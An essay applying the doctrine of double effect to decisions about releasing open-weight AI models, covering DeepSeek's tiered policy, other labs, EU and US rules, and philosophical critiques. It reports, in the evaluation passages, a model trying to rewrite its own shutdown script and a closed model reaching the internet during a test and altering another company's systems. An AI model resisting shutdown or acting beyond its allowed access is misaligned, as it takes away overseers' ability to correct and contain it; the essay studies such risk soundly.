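DeepSeek offers its models both as downloads and through its own website and API. Each needs separate approval, so a model approved for hosting isn't automatically approved for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Staff assess the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of large numbers of people, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. For each risk, Cheng explains, they ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the risk acceptable.

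The filters on DeepSeek's own service don't come with downloaded weights, so the company has to test every open candidate without them. ChinaTechNews reports that in a November evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. Switching off the filters is a milder test than the malicious fine-tuning OpenAI used on gpt-oss, because it leaves in place the refusals trained into the weights.

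DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards (preferably ones that last after release), tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
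| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which the company records internally, and the committee's approval |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that staff choose a tier for each risk area separately and don't use the model's overall ranking. A mediocre general model that was unusually good at hacking could therefore still reach L3.

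A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. DeepSeek took its five red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each depends on where the model is running, who poses the threat and what the model would enable them to do. The company gives no figure for the margin and doesn't promise to publish its analysis. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

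On 4 December the document disappeared from DeepSeek's website, the news site Guancha reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Guancha worked from copies that readers had saved and gave no reason for the removal. The next day, ChinaTechNews described the policy as if it were in force and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek may well still follow the rules, since the summary described an internal framework, but holding the company to them is harder now that it no longer displays them.

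### Matching the policy to double effect

| Part of DeepSeek's policy | Closest part of double effect |
|---|---|
| The position that openness is not a risk in itself | Nature of the act |
| Reasons for release, published with each model | Right intention, but only as evidence |
| No counterpart | Concurrence |
| Separate approval for weights, tests without filters, staged release | Due diligence |
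| Tiers and estimates of risk | Proportionality, on the side of harm |
| Red lines and the safety margin | No counterpart, since they cap the harm whatever the benefits |
| Approval by the ethics committee | No counterpart, since the doctrine doesn't specify who should judge |

DeepSeek's position on openness addresses the first condition for all its releases at once. That is reasonable for a company that publishes general-purpose models, but would be a mistake as a universal rule. A model built to make sexual images of real people would probably rank as L1 in all four areas, even though publishing it is wrong in itself.

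Double effect's test of intention concerns the developer's aims, but the question about what a model tends to do concerns only the model's behaviour. Liu describes DeepSeek's distinction between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to. A company that published a hacking model to frighten businesses into buying protection would get the same test results and the same tier as one that published an identical model to help programmers.

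The policy partly traces how harm comes about, because its red lines take account of the attacker and of what the model adds. It has no such procedure for benefits, so staff could follow every step and never notice that a benefit they were counting on depended on misuse. Few developers plan on benefits of that kind, so the omission rarely changes a verdict, but it would be easy to fix. The committee could ask for a page explaining who is supposed to benefit and whether they would still benefit if nobody misused the model.

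DeepSeek comes closer on proportionality. Cheng lists five things that staff record for each kind of harm: its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its source, the release's marginal contribution, and its cumulative contribution. These cover three of the five standards in the Catholic manuals: how bad the effect is, how certain it is, and how far it depends on the act. The manuals have no standard like cumulative contribution, but DeepSeek is right to include it because many small increases can add up to a large one. The policy leaves out the other two standards, which are how close the developer's help is to the wrongdoing and how strong its duty is to the victims.

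The larger gap is that none of the reported requirements for any tier depends on how large a model's benefits are, even though ChinaTechNews reports that the framework weighs misuse against defensive benefits, such as security teams running models on their own machines. If a model stays far enough below the red lines, DeepSeek can publish it even if hardly anyone needs it. Under double effect, a trivial benefit couldn't justify a serious foreseen harm, so the coding laboratory would still have to show that programmers and security teams gained enough to justify that harm.

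Above a red line, however, DeepSeek would refuse to publish a model no matter how great the benefits, while the proportionality condition alone might allow the release. A fixed limit seems wiser for catastrophic harm, because developers are most likely to talk themselves into a release when they believe the benefits are enormous.

DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases. The committee that makes the decision is less independent, because its members are company staff, including product and operations staff, and outside experts join only by invitation. An outside member with a vote would be a better check on commercial pressure.

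Cheng reports that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms are meant to cover the harms in the policy. But ChinaTechNews notes that the company mostly uses the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the software for, so DeepSeek would need to add separate terms to forbid the misuse.

### Tiers that move

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, so an unchanged model can move between tiers. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. The coding laboratory's model scores 62, which puts it in L2, so the laboratory does the red-line analysis, gets approval and publishes. A second laboratory then finishes a model that scores 61. It would have been L2 before the first laboratory's release, but it is now L1 and needs no red-line analysis. If the best closed model later reaches 95, an open candidate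 that scores 85 moves from L3 to L2.

A model weaker than one already available often adds little risk, which is the argument for moving tiers. But a red line concerns what people can do with a model, and a model doesn't become safer because another company has released a more dangerous one. If a careless developer released a model well beyond a red line, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one as L1 without having to compare it with the line. The record of cumulative contribution might alert staff to the problem, but no account of the policy explains what they would then have to do. DeepSeek could close the gap by requiring a red-line analysis of every model above a fixed level of ability.

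DeepSeek's rules become stricter when other developers are more cautious. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If the leading closed models improve more slowly, DeepSeek will catch up with them sooner, and more of its models will reach L3, its top tier. If closed developers raced each other instead, DeepSeek could publish increasingly dangerous models without any of them reaching L3.

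### Other developers

Meta's first *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025 and since revised, used descriptions of harm instead of a ranking. Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, and wouldn't release one that gave an attacker significant help. Staff therefore had to ask what an attacker could do only with the model, which is closer to the manuals' question about how far a harm depends on the act. Like DeepSeek's policy, the framework focused on harm and had no test of the company's own purpose.

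Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version of September 2025, sets levels of dangerous ability and recommends how well Google should protect the weights of a model that reaches each one, to stop thieves from getting the weights and stripping out the safeguards. Google also publishes open-weight models, called Gemma. The security recommendations indirectly limit open releases, because it would make little sense to guard a model's weights against theft and then offer them for download. The recommendations don't help with the harder decision of whether to release a model that is below those levels but would still make some crimes easier.

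Three Chinese companies, including Alibaba, have tried to limit their models' hacking skills directly. On 16 November Alibaba launched its largest model, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights private. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with the company's earlier flagships. Alibaba also removed training data to limit the model's use in cyberattacks while keeping its defensive functions, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026). In early December it opened a much smaller model from the same family. A developer might open only the smaller model to follow Connell's instruction to take the less harmful route, or simply to charge for its best model.

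Tencent made similar cuts to an open-weight model, Hy4. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026) reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that Tencent removed the model's ability to hack but kept its ability to defend. "Removed" is probably too strong, because Moonshot made comparable cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could still exploit most of the software flaws in the company's test. Measures like these count towards due diligence and reduce the harm that the benefits have to justify, but they don't exempt any of the three companies from the other conditions.

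### European law

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and customers. Open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

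Above that threshold, Article 55 imposes the same duties on developers of open and closed models. They must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties correspond to due diligence and the part of proportionality that concerns harm. The Act also defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable" effects, much as Uniacke holds people responsible for misuse they can reasonably foresee.

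Article 55 does not require a developer to show that a particular release does enough good to justify its harm. The legislators made a rough judgement of that kind in advance. They set lighter rules for open models because, as they explain in the Act's introductory recitals, such models contribute to research and innovation, but they withdrew most of that relief where the danger was greatest. Developers therefore avoid a difficult calculation, but two models with the same risks get the same treatment even if one is far more useful.

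A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It names almost the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy, plus radiological and nuclear weapons, and also calls for safety margins. Its security commitments don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. That exemption makes more sense than DeepSeek's L1 tier, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than a free one, but like that tier, it covers more capable models as open models improve.

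European law applies a test of the nature of the act in its ban on systems intended to make non-consensual intimate images. It has no test of the developer's intention or of concurrence for general-purpose models.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines, and it can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could end access to a hosted model, but if the weights have been published, it would stop only the official downloads. The Act doesn't make developers get permission before they publish, so a recall may come too late for open-weight models, where it matters most.

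### American rules

The US government has disclosed little about its voluntary safety review for advanced models. In August 2026 the review apparently excluded open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the government should still review them.

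MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, a mistake by an outside testing company let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. He argues that it would be odd to examine the model Meta can switch off and exempt the one it can't. Double effect supports his argument, because a developer about to lose control of a model owes more investigation beforehand.

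A common objection is that reviewing an open model is pointless because criminals will use altered copies. A good reply is that reviewers should test altered copies too, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. That is true, but it is a weaker reply, because a company that runs a closed model can at least close the account of a customer who does this.

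MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. Critics say this would stop only honest users, because copies spread around the world within minutes. He answers that most people get models from hosting sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both. A ban would probably deter beginners more than skilled criminals or foreign governments, but it would still be useful because beginners' crimes depend most on a model being easy to get. MacCarthy accepts that covering companies and customers outside American jurisdiction would require an agreement with other countries, especially China.

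Export controls have had a more dramatic effect, but on closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A developer that had already published the weights could not have cut off access for everyone. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if the government applies them at the right points.

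Whether an export licence is granted depends mainly on who would receive a technology and what they might do with it. This resembles vetted access, one of the safer alternatives a diligent developer would consider, but it tests none of the four conditions. American export rules also generally exclude information that anyone can freely obtain, and a 2025 rule on model weights, which the government withdrew within months, explicitly exempted published ones. Double effect would put the heavier burden on publication, but under export rules a laboratory might need a licence to let one foreign customer use its model under supervision and none to publish the weights, unless the government issued an order about that model.

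## Is the doctrine too elastic to serve as a checklist?

A company could add double effect's questions about aims and benefits to a policy like DeepSeek's, but critics of the doctrine would expect the answers to be of little use. They say that people who already want a particular verdict can get it by choosing how to describe the act, the aim or the effects. If they are right, a laboratory that passes its own checklist learns only that it wanted to publish. This elasticity is a more serious fault than vagueness, which only leaves hard cases undecided. Two reviewers can follow an elastic rule carefully, say nothing false about a release, and reach opposite verdicts with equal confidence.

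### Pascal and Anscombe on abuse

The most famous version of the charge is in Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), a satire on Jesuit casuists, the theologians who ruled on difficult cases of conscience. In the seventh letter (excerpted in Law and Religion Forum, 2015), a monk explains the "grand method of directing the intention". Under this method, a man who is slapped may not hit back for revenge, but he may do so to protect his honour, even with a sword. A son may wish for his father's death if he wants the inheritance and bears his father no ill will. Pascal's narrator foresees that "everything will be permitted".

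The full doctrine rules out the swordsman's act. He wounds his enemy as a means of saving face, which the third condition forbids, and a slap is hardly a serious enough reason under the fourth. Pascal is therefore mainly criticizing the second condition used on its own. Law and Religion Forum blurs the difference between that condition and the full doctrine when it describes double effect as the idea that a person may do something evil if their state of mind isn't culpable.

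Another of Pascal's examples is harder to dismiss. A gentleman is challenged to a duel, which the Church forbids. One casuist says that he may go to the appointed place if he means only to defend himself should his challenger attack. The casuist calls the action, viewed by itself, "perfectly indifferent", because there is nothing wrong with strolling in a field. The first condition uses almost the same wording, since it requires an act to be good or at least indifferent. The narrator replies that this isn't strictly permitting duelling, because the casuist is so sure duelling is forbidden that he avoids calling the act he allows a duel. A laboratory would be doing much the same if it described releasing a model as copying a file to a server.

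In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) defended double effect but was scathing about how her fellow Catholics used it. She thought Christian ethics would collapse without the doctrine. If people were as responsible for what they foresee as for what they do, anyone who refused to do something wicked would be a murderer whenever an innocent person died as a result. People could only weigh one evil against another, so nothing would be absolutely forbidden. Yet she thought "double-think about double effect" had led Catholics to accept the bombing of whole cities.

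Anscombe blamed a theory of mind that became influential in the seventeenth century and treats an intention as an inner act people can produce at will. On that theory, anyone can make an action lawful with "a little speech" to themselves about what they mean to be doing. A servant could hold the ladder for his criminal master and tell himself that he was only trying to keep his job. She answered that people intend the means they choose, whatever they tell themselves.

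This answer works against the simplest kind of abuse. A reviewer can ask whether the laboratory's plan would still succeed without the break-ins, and the answer depends on the plan, however well the mission statement is written. Anscombe admitted that in borderline cases it is hard to separate a person's means from something that inevitably comes with them. She added, quoting Samuel Johnson, that the existence of twilight doesn't stop us telling day from night.

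### Harms that are very close to the means

Philosophers call the difficulty in these borderline cases the closeness problem. They usually illustrate it with the two operations Murphy tried to distinguish, removing a pregnant woman's cancerous womb and crushing the skull of a fetus trapped in the birth canal. Catholic moralists have traditionally allowed the first and condemned the second as intentional killing. But the second surgeon could say that he only needs to make the skull smaller, and that he would be glad if the fetus survived.

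If this excuse works, hardly anyone intends a death. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If the excuse fails because crushing a skull is certain to kill, the doctrine can't excuse the first surgeon either, since removing the womb is equally certain to kill. In *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, Roughley quotes the philosopher John Harris's complaint that people can define intention narrowly enough "to yield any answer that is wanted". Roughley thinks the bombers are a clear case for the doctrine, but that applying it to the operations is dubious.

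Warren Quinn replied that we should ask whether the agent is deliberately making use of the victims, rather than how close the harm is. The surgeon who crushes the skull does something to the fetus to save the mother, whereas the surgeon who removes the womb doesn't need anything to happen to the fetus. Quinn thought harming people in this way could be justified, but that it needed a greater benefit than other harm does.

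Shelly Kagan raised a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops. Suppose someone shoves a soldier onto a grenade to protect the others nearby. We would say the person intended the harm to the soldier as a means. But a soldier who throws himself on the grenade uses his own body in the same way, and defenders of double effect usually say he merely foresees his death. Quinn's wider category therefore includes some of the acts that people use the doctrine to excuse. This is less of a problem for decisions about AI models, because the soldier who throws himself on the grenade chooses the risk and the victims of a break-in don't.

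In a 2015 paper, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless examined several attempts to solve the closeness problem and concluded that none succeeds. They had already defended a principle similar to Quinn's, so they were rejecting the doctrine's traditional wording, not the whole doctrine.

In *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Moschella (2023) instead accepts a very narrow definition of intention. On this definition, the soldier intends to muffle the blast, not to die. Even someone who pushes a heavy man in front of a runaway trolley, so that his body will stop it before it hits five people, doesn't strictly intend the man's death. The push is still wrong because it is unfair to use him like that against his will. Moschella treats fairness as part of the proportionality condition, so she doesn't have to decide how closely a harm must be tied to what someone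 intends before it counts as intended too. But her approach relies more on proportionality, which is itself easy to stretch.

The closeness problem hardly affects the coding laboratory. Its plan requires programmers to download the model, and an intrusion at a hospital is much less closely connected to those downloads than a death is to a crushed skull. The problem does affect the security firm that publishes a hacking model to frighten businesses into buying protection. Under Quinn's version, the firm can't excuse itself by saying that it needs only the fear, because it needs intruders to get into real companies' systems. A checklist could therefore include the question of whether the plan requires anything to happen to the victims, which is harder to evade than the question of whether the developer intends them harm.

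### Disapproval and intention

Another worry is that people judge whether a harm was intended by whether they approve of it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman noticed this in 1976. Knobe tested it on 78 people in a Manhattan park for *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003).

One group read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. A second group read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the first group, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of the second group said that he had helped it intentionally, although his motive and indifference were the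 same in both stories.

Knobe got a similar result from 42 people who read about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of danger, 30% said he had done so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 points of blame out of 6 for the bad effects, but only 1.4 points of praise for the good ones.

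Most people seem to have called the harm intentional because they thought it was, not just to avoid appearing to excuse the chairman. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler asked 67 people to rank four statements, one of which blamed him for harming the environment knowingly but not intentionally. Only 21% put this statement first, while 52% preferred the one that blamed him for harming it both knowingly and intentionally. Sytsma and colleagues also list studies that found the same effect in other languages and populations.

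Suppose the coding laboratory's director said, "I don't care about break-ins, I just want programmers to use our model." These results suggest that a reviewer who already thought the release was reckless would probably say the laboratory caused the break-ins intentionally, while one who admired the release might call them a side effect. Their answers on the intention condition would then only reflect their opinion of the release.

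But Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, which isn't quite the test in double effect. He would have made the same profit if the environment had escaped damage, so under the doctrine he didn't intend the damage, however badly he behaved. Asking reviewers only whether the plan needs the misuse, without the word "intentionally", can avoid some of the bias. Disapproval may distort answers to that question too, but these experiments didn't test whether it does.

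### Does intention affect whether an act is permissible?

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in a 1991 article on self-defence that philosophers had misunderstood why intention matters. In her view, a person's intentions reveal something about the person but don't settle whether the act is permissible. She imagines a pilot ordered to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital and asks whether he may do it. She thinks it would be very odd to reply that it depends on his intentions. The pilot needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war.

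T. M. Scanlon developed this idea in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguishes using a principle to decide what to do from using it to criticise how someone decided. In an example that Moschella discusses, Scanlon promises to sell someone his house, then breaks the promise because another buyer offers more. His selfishness is a fault in how he decided, but the sale is wrong because it breaks his promise. He explains the two bombers the same way. The rules of war permit deadly force only when it is expected to bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and when the harm to civilians is proportionate and as small as possible. Terror bombing breaks those rules whatever the pilot is thinking.

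Suppose two laboratories publish identical models with identical safeguards. One wants to help programmers, and the other hopes that attacks using its model will help it sell security software. If both releases lead to the same attacks and the same benefits, Scanlon's argument suggests that either both are permissible or neither is, although the second laboratory's motive is much worse. On this view, the intention condition wouldn't belong on a checklist for deciding whether to publish even if people couldn't stretch it.

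Moschella replies that Scanlon needs to explain why his rules of war allow an army to kill civilians as a side effect of destroying a factory, but not to kill them in order to demoralise the enemy and end the war sooner. She suspects he tailored his principle to give the right answer about the bombers. Her own explanation comes from natural law theory, which holds that reason directs us towards certain basic goods, including life, knowledge and friendship. People who choose to destroy one of these goods, even as a means, set their will against it. Nobody can avoid all unintended damage to these goods, since even spending an evening writing a paper takes time away from friends. The absolute prohibitions can therefore cover only what people intend.

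Moschella also gives the example of a bystander who can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill a politician whose policies the bystander considers harmful. She thinks diverting it is right if the bystander intends only to save the five, but wrong if the bystander also intends the politician's death. She asks us to imagine giving the politician's widower an honest account of each case.

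The widower would surely care about the difference, but he might care because of what it revealed about the person who killed his wife. If the second bystander may not touch the switch, five people die because of somebody's bad motive. Moschella could say that the bystander should divert the trolley for the right reason. But then only the motive needs correcting and the diversion itself is permissible, which is close to what Scanlon believes. Scanlon is more convincing on this example, though Moschella's question about his rules of war is harder to answer. She accepts that her defence depends on natural law theory or something like it, which many developers would not share.

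Even a laboratory that sided with Scanlon should keep asking about aims, because they help predict what a company will do next. A company that profits from frightened customers has less reason to warn software makers about flaws after the release. Its aims would affect the estimate of harm without being a separate condition.

### The same release judged twice

In the next table, two reviewers apply the checklist to the coding laboratory's release, one who wants to publish the model and one who doesn't. Both start from the laboratory's own figures and its requirement that the benefits be at least twice the harm. In its calculation, intruders use the model in 1,000 break-ins costing $100,000 each, 800 of which would have happened anyway.

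| Choice | Favourable reviewer | Unfavourable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the act | Publishing a general-purpose coding tool (passes) | Permanently giving anonymous criminals a tool for break-ins (fails) |
| Stated aim | Helping programmers and security teams (passes) | Reaching the investors' download target with the help of intruders (barely passes) |
| Baseline for harm | Intruders have other tools, so 200 additional break-ins count: $20 million | Intruders have no other tools, so all 1,000 count: $100 million |
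| Benefits counted | All the work that companies do with the model, plus the break-ins that defenders stop: $190 million | Only work that companies couldn't do otherwise, and nothing for defence, "which needs attackers": $35 million |
| Benefits divided by harm | 9.5 | 0.35 |
| Verdict | Publish | Don't publish |

The favourable ratio is about 27 times the unfavourable one, although neither reviewer invented a number. The laboratory itself calculated $50 million of benefits against $20 million of harm, a ratio of 2.5.

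Changing the description of the act turns a pass into a failure, but outsiders can catch this fairly easily by looking at what the laboratory built and what most people do with similar models. They would find programmers writing software, so describing the act as releasing "a tool for break-ins" leaves out the typical use. Describing it as "copying a file" would be just as misleading, because that makes the release sound harmless.

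The stated aim changes much less. Almost any aim that a laboratory would admit to passes, so the second condition is more weak than elastic. The unfavourable reviewer misuses the third condition by excluding the work of defenders, which is a real benefit because it stops attacks that would have happened without the release. This exclusion alone would cut the ratio from 2.5 to 1.75 and reverse the verdict, but another reviewer can find the mistake by tracing cause and effect.

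Proportionality is the most elastic of the doctrine's conditions. Changing only the baseline for harm cuts the ratio of benefit to harm from 2.5 to 0.5, and counting all the companies' work raises it to 9.5. No fact about the model shows which baseline is correct, since each fits a reasonable question about the release.

*Double Think and Double Effect* (Windass, 1963) describes the same pattern in an example much like the laboratory's. A man sells sporting shotguns in a district where violence is likely. Selling them is lawful, he doesn't want anyone to get hurt, and his living doesn't depend on the violence. Windass says he is soon "in the clear on the first three counts" and only has to weigh the good against the evil, which is harder than it sounds.

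Roughley argues that the first three conditions aren't separate. The first repeats the second because an act without any intention is only a bodily movement, which is the point that troubled Murphy. The third also repeats the second. Suppose a pilot bombs a weapons depot, and the enemy surrenders only because the raid also killed children nearby, which was never part of the pilot's plan. If the third condition concerns what actually happened, the raid was impermissible because it led to peace, and it would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. That is absurd, so the third condition must concern the pilot's plan, which the second already covers.

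A laboratory has good reason not to boast that its release passed three of the four tests, because a single flattering account of its plan could have produced all three passes. Asking the questions separately is still useful, because reviewers use different evidence to answer each one.

Both reviewers in the table stretch proportionality by treating intruders and companies differently. The favourable one assumes that only intruders have alternatives, and the unfavourable one assumes that only companies do. If both reviewers had to assume that everyone has alternatives, the ratio would be 2.5. If they had to assume that nobody does, and kept the defence figure unchanged, it would be 1.9. Requiring consistency therefore removes most of the difference between their ratios. But only the 2.5 ratio passes the two-to-one test, so somebody still has to choose the baseline.

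### Five possible repairs

The laboratory could make these choices before it knows which ones would help, by adopting a standard form for all its models and completing the relevant parts before training begins. The form would describe the act by the model's most common uses, apply one baseline to both benefits and harms, and state the required ratio. This answers Pascal's example of the stroll and resolves most of the disagreement in the table. It doesn't answer Thomson and Scanlon, or establish whether 700 or 800 of the break-ins would have happened anyway. A form shared across the industry would be better, because a laboratory could design its own to suit the models it expects to build.

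Limits that no benefit can outweigh would address the most dangerous stretching of the doctrine. Anscombe called the absolute prohibitions "bedrock" and thought that people should weigh consequences only within them. Similarly, a red line like DeepSeek's could rule out any model that gave amateurs serious help with weapons of mass destruction. People could still argue about whether a particular model had crossed the line, but no promised benefit, even a cure for cancer, could justify releasing one that had.

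Such a limit adds to double effect by covering harm that the laboratory only foresees, which the doctrine would leave to proportionality. Anscombe's prohibitions cover what people choose as an end or a means. Limits on foreseen harm have to be few because, as Moschella points out, nobody can avoid all unintended damage. This one is easy enough to obey, since the laboratory only has to keep the weights private.

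The third repair is to make the laboratory prove its case. The proportionality condition already supports this, because it requires a serious reason to permit the harm. The laboratory's calculation justifies release only if at least 750 of the 1,000 break-ins would have happened anyway. If the evidence fits any number from 650 to 800, the laboratory hasn't shown this and shouldn't publish yet. The rule stops staff from settling every doubt in favour of release, but an opponent could still demand a certainty that no test can provide. The laboratory should therefore fix the standard of proof in advance too, perhaps requiring more likely than not where the danger is ordinary crime and much stronger evidence where it is mass death.

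Outside judges would reduce the influence of money and ambition, but they wouldn't remove the bias that Knobe found, because the people in the park had no stake in the chairman's company either. Dividing the work between two panels might help. One would read the plan and the forecasts and decide whether the plan needed any misuse, without being told how much harm to expect. The other would estimate the harm. Nobody has tested this arrangement on a model release, but it would at least make horror at the harm less likely to influence the judgement about the plan.

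Outsiders could also apply a test that Moschella proposes. She thinks basic goods can't be measured on a common scale, so proportionality usually can't be judged by adding up values. She asks instead whether the agent is being fair to the people who will suffer. An army that plans to bomb a minor factory in a crowded city should ask whether it would still do so if its own captured soldiers were held in a camp next door. The coding laboratory could ask whether it would still publish if the additional break-ins were to hit the hospitals that treat its employees' families.

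This test can catch a laboratory that has justified serious harm to a few people by adding up small conveniences for many. But it is also elastic, because a director who enjoys taking risks might sincerely say yes. People who run small clinics would probably give a more useful answer.

Finally, the laboratory could publish its reasoning. Pascal could attack the casuists by name because they had put their rulings and arguments into print. If the laboratory publishes its description, baseline and figures, critics can repeat the calculation with different choices, as in the table. Publication doesn't prevent stretching, but it lets other people see it. To be of much use, publication has to come before the release. The laboratory would also have to withhold details that would help an attacker, and critics couldn't check those.

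Windass would have doubted this exercise, since he called it an illusion to think that improving the system would be enough. By his account, Spanish theologians worked out the conditions mainly to reassure people with overactive consciences, such as a student worried about reading indecent Latin poetry. Later moralists used the same technical language to discuss the firebombing of Hamburg, and he thought it had helped them lose sight of what they were discussing. The laboratory's staff could likewise complete the whole form without picturing a clinic that can't open its patients' records. The form can't make them picture it, but hearing from the clinic's staff might.

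### What is left of double effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further criticism from Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre. They argue that once someone spells out the specific principles that explain why a particular harm is permissible, those principles justify it on their own and double effect adds nothing. The repairs seem to support this, since a chemical company could set fixed baselines and absolute limits, accept the burden of proof, invite outside reviewers and publish its reasons without using double effect.

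For an ordinary release, the criticism is largely correct. The coding laboratory's plan doesn't depend on misuse, so the repaired checklist amounts to a careful comparison of benefits and harms, with a safety margin and a few fixed limits. A good risk assessment that also counted benefits would reach the same verdict. Proportionality still requires benefits serious enough to justify the harm, which some release policies don't, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis could include a similar rule.

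The two methods lead to different verdicts when the benefit comes from the misuse. Suppose the director who wants to teach hospitals a lesson expects the release to cause 200 additional break-ins at hospitals, at a cost of $20 million. The shock will make other hospitals repair their networks, preventing $60 million in later losses. The benefits are three times the harm, so the release passes the two-to-one test. Under a risk assessment that only adds up the effects, the model should be published if it stays below the fixed limits.

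The concurrence condition excludes the $60 million, because it comes from the attacks. That leaves no benefit to justify the $20 million of harm. A risk assessor could get the same result by adding a rule that a benefit doesn't count if it comes from harming people who haven't agreed to it, but that rule is the third condition.

Someone who agreed with Thomson and Scanlon could also accept this rule, because it concerns what can justify a release and doesn't depend on the director's state of mind. It also avoids Roughley's absurd result about the pilot, as long as reviewers apply it only to the benefits a developer is counting on when it decides to release a model. If a break-in that nobody wanted later leads a hospital to improve its security, that doesn't make the earlier release wrong.
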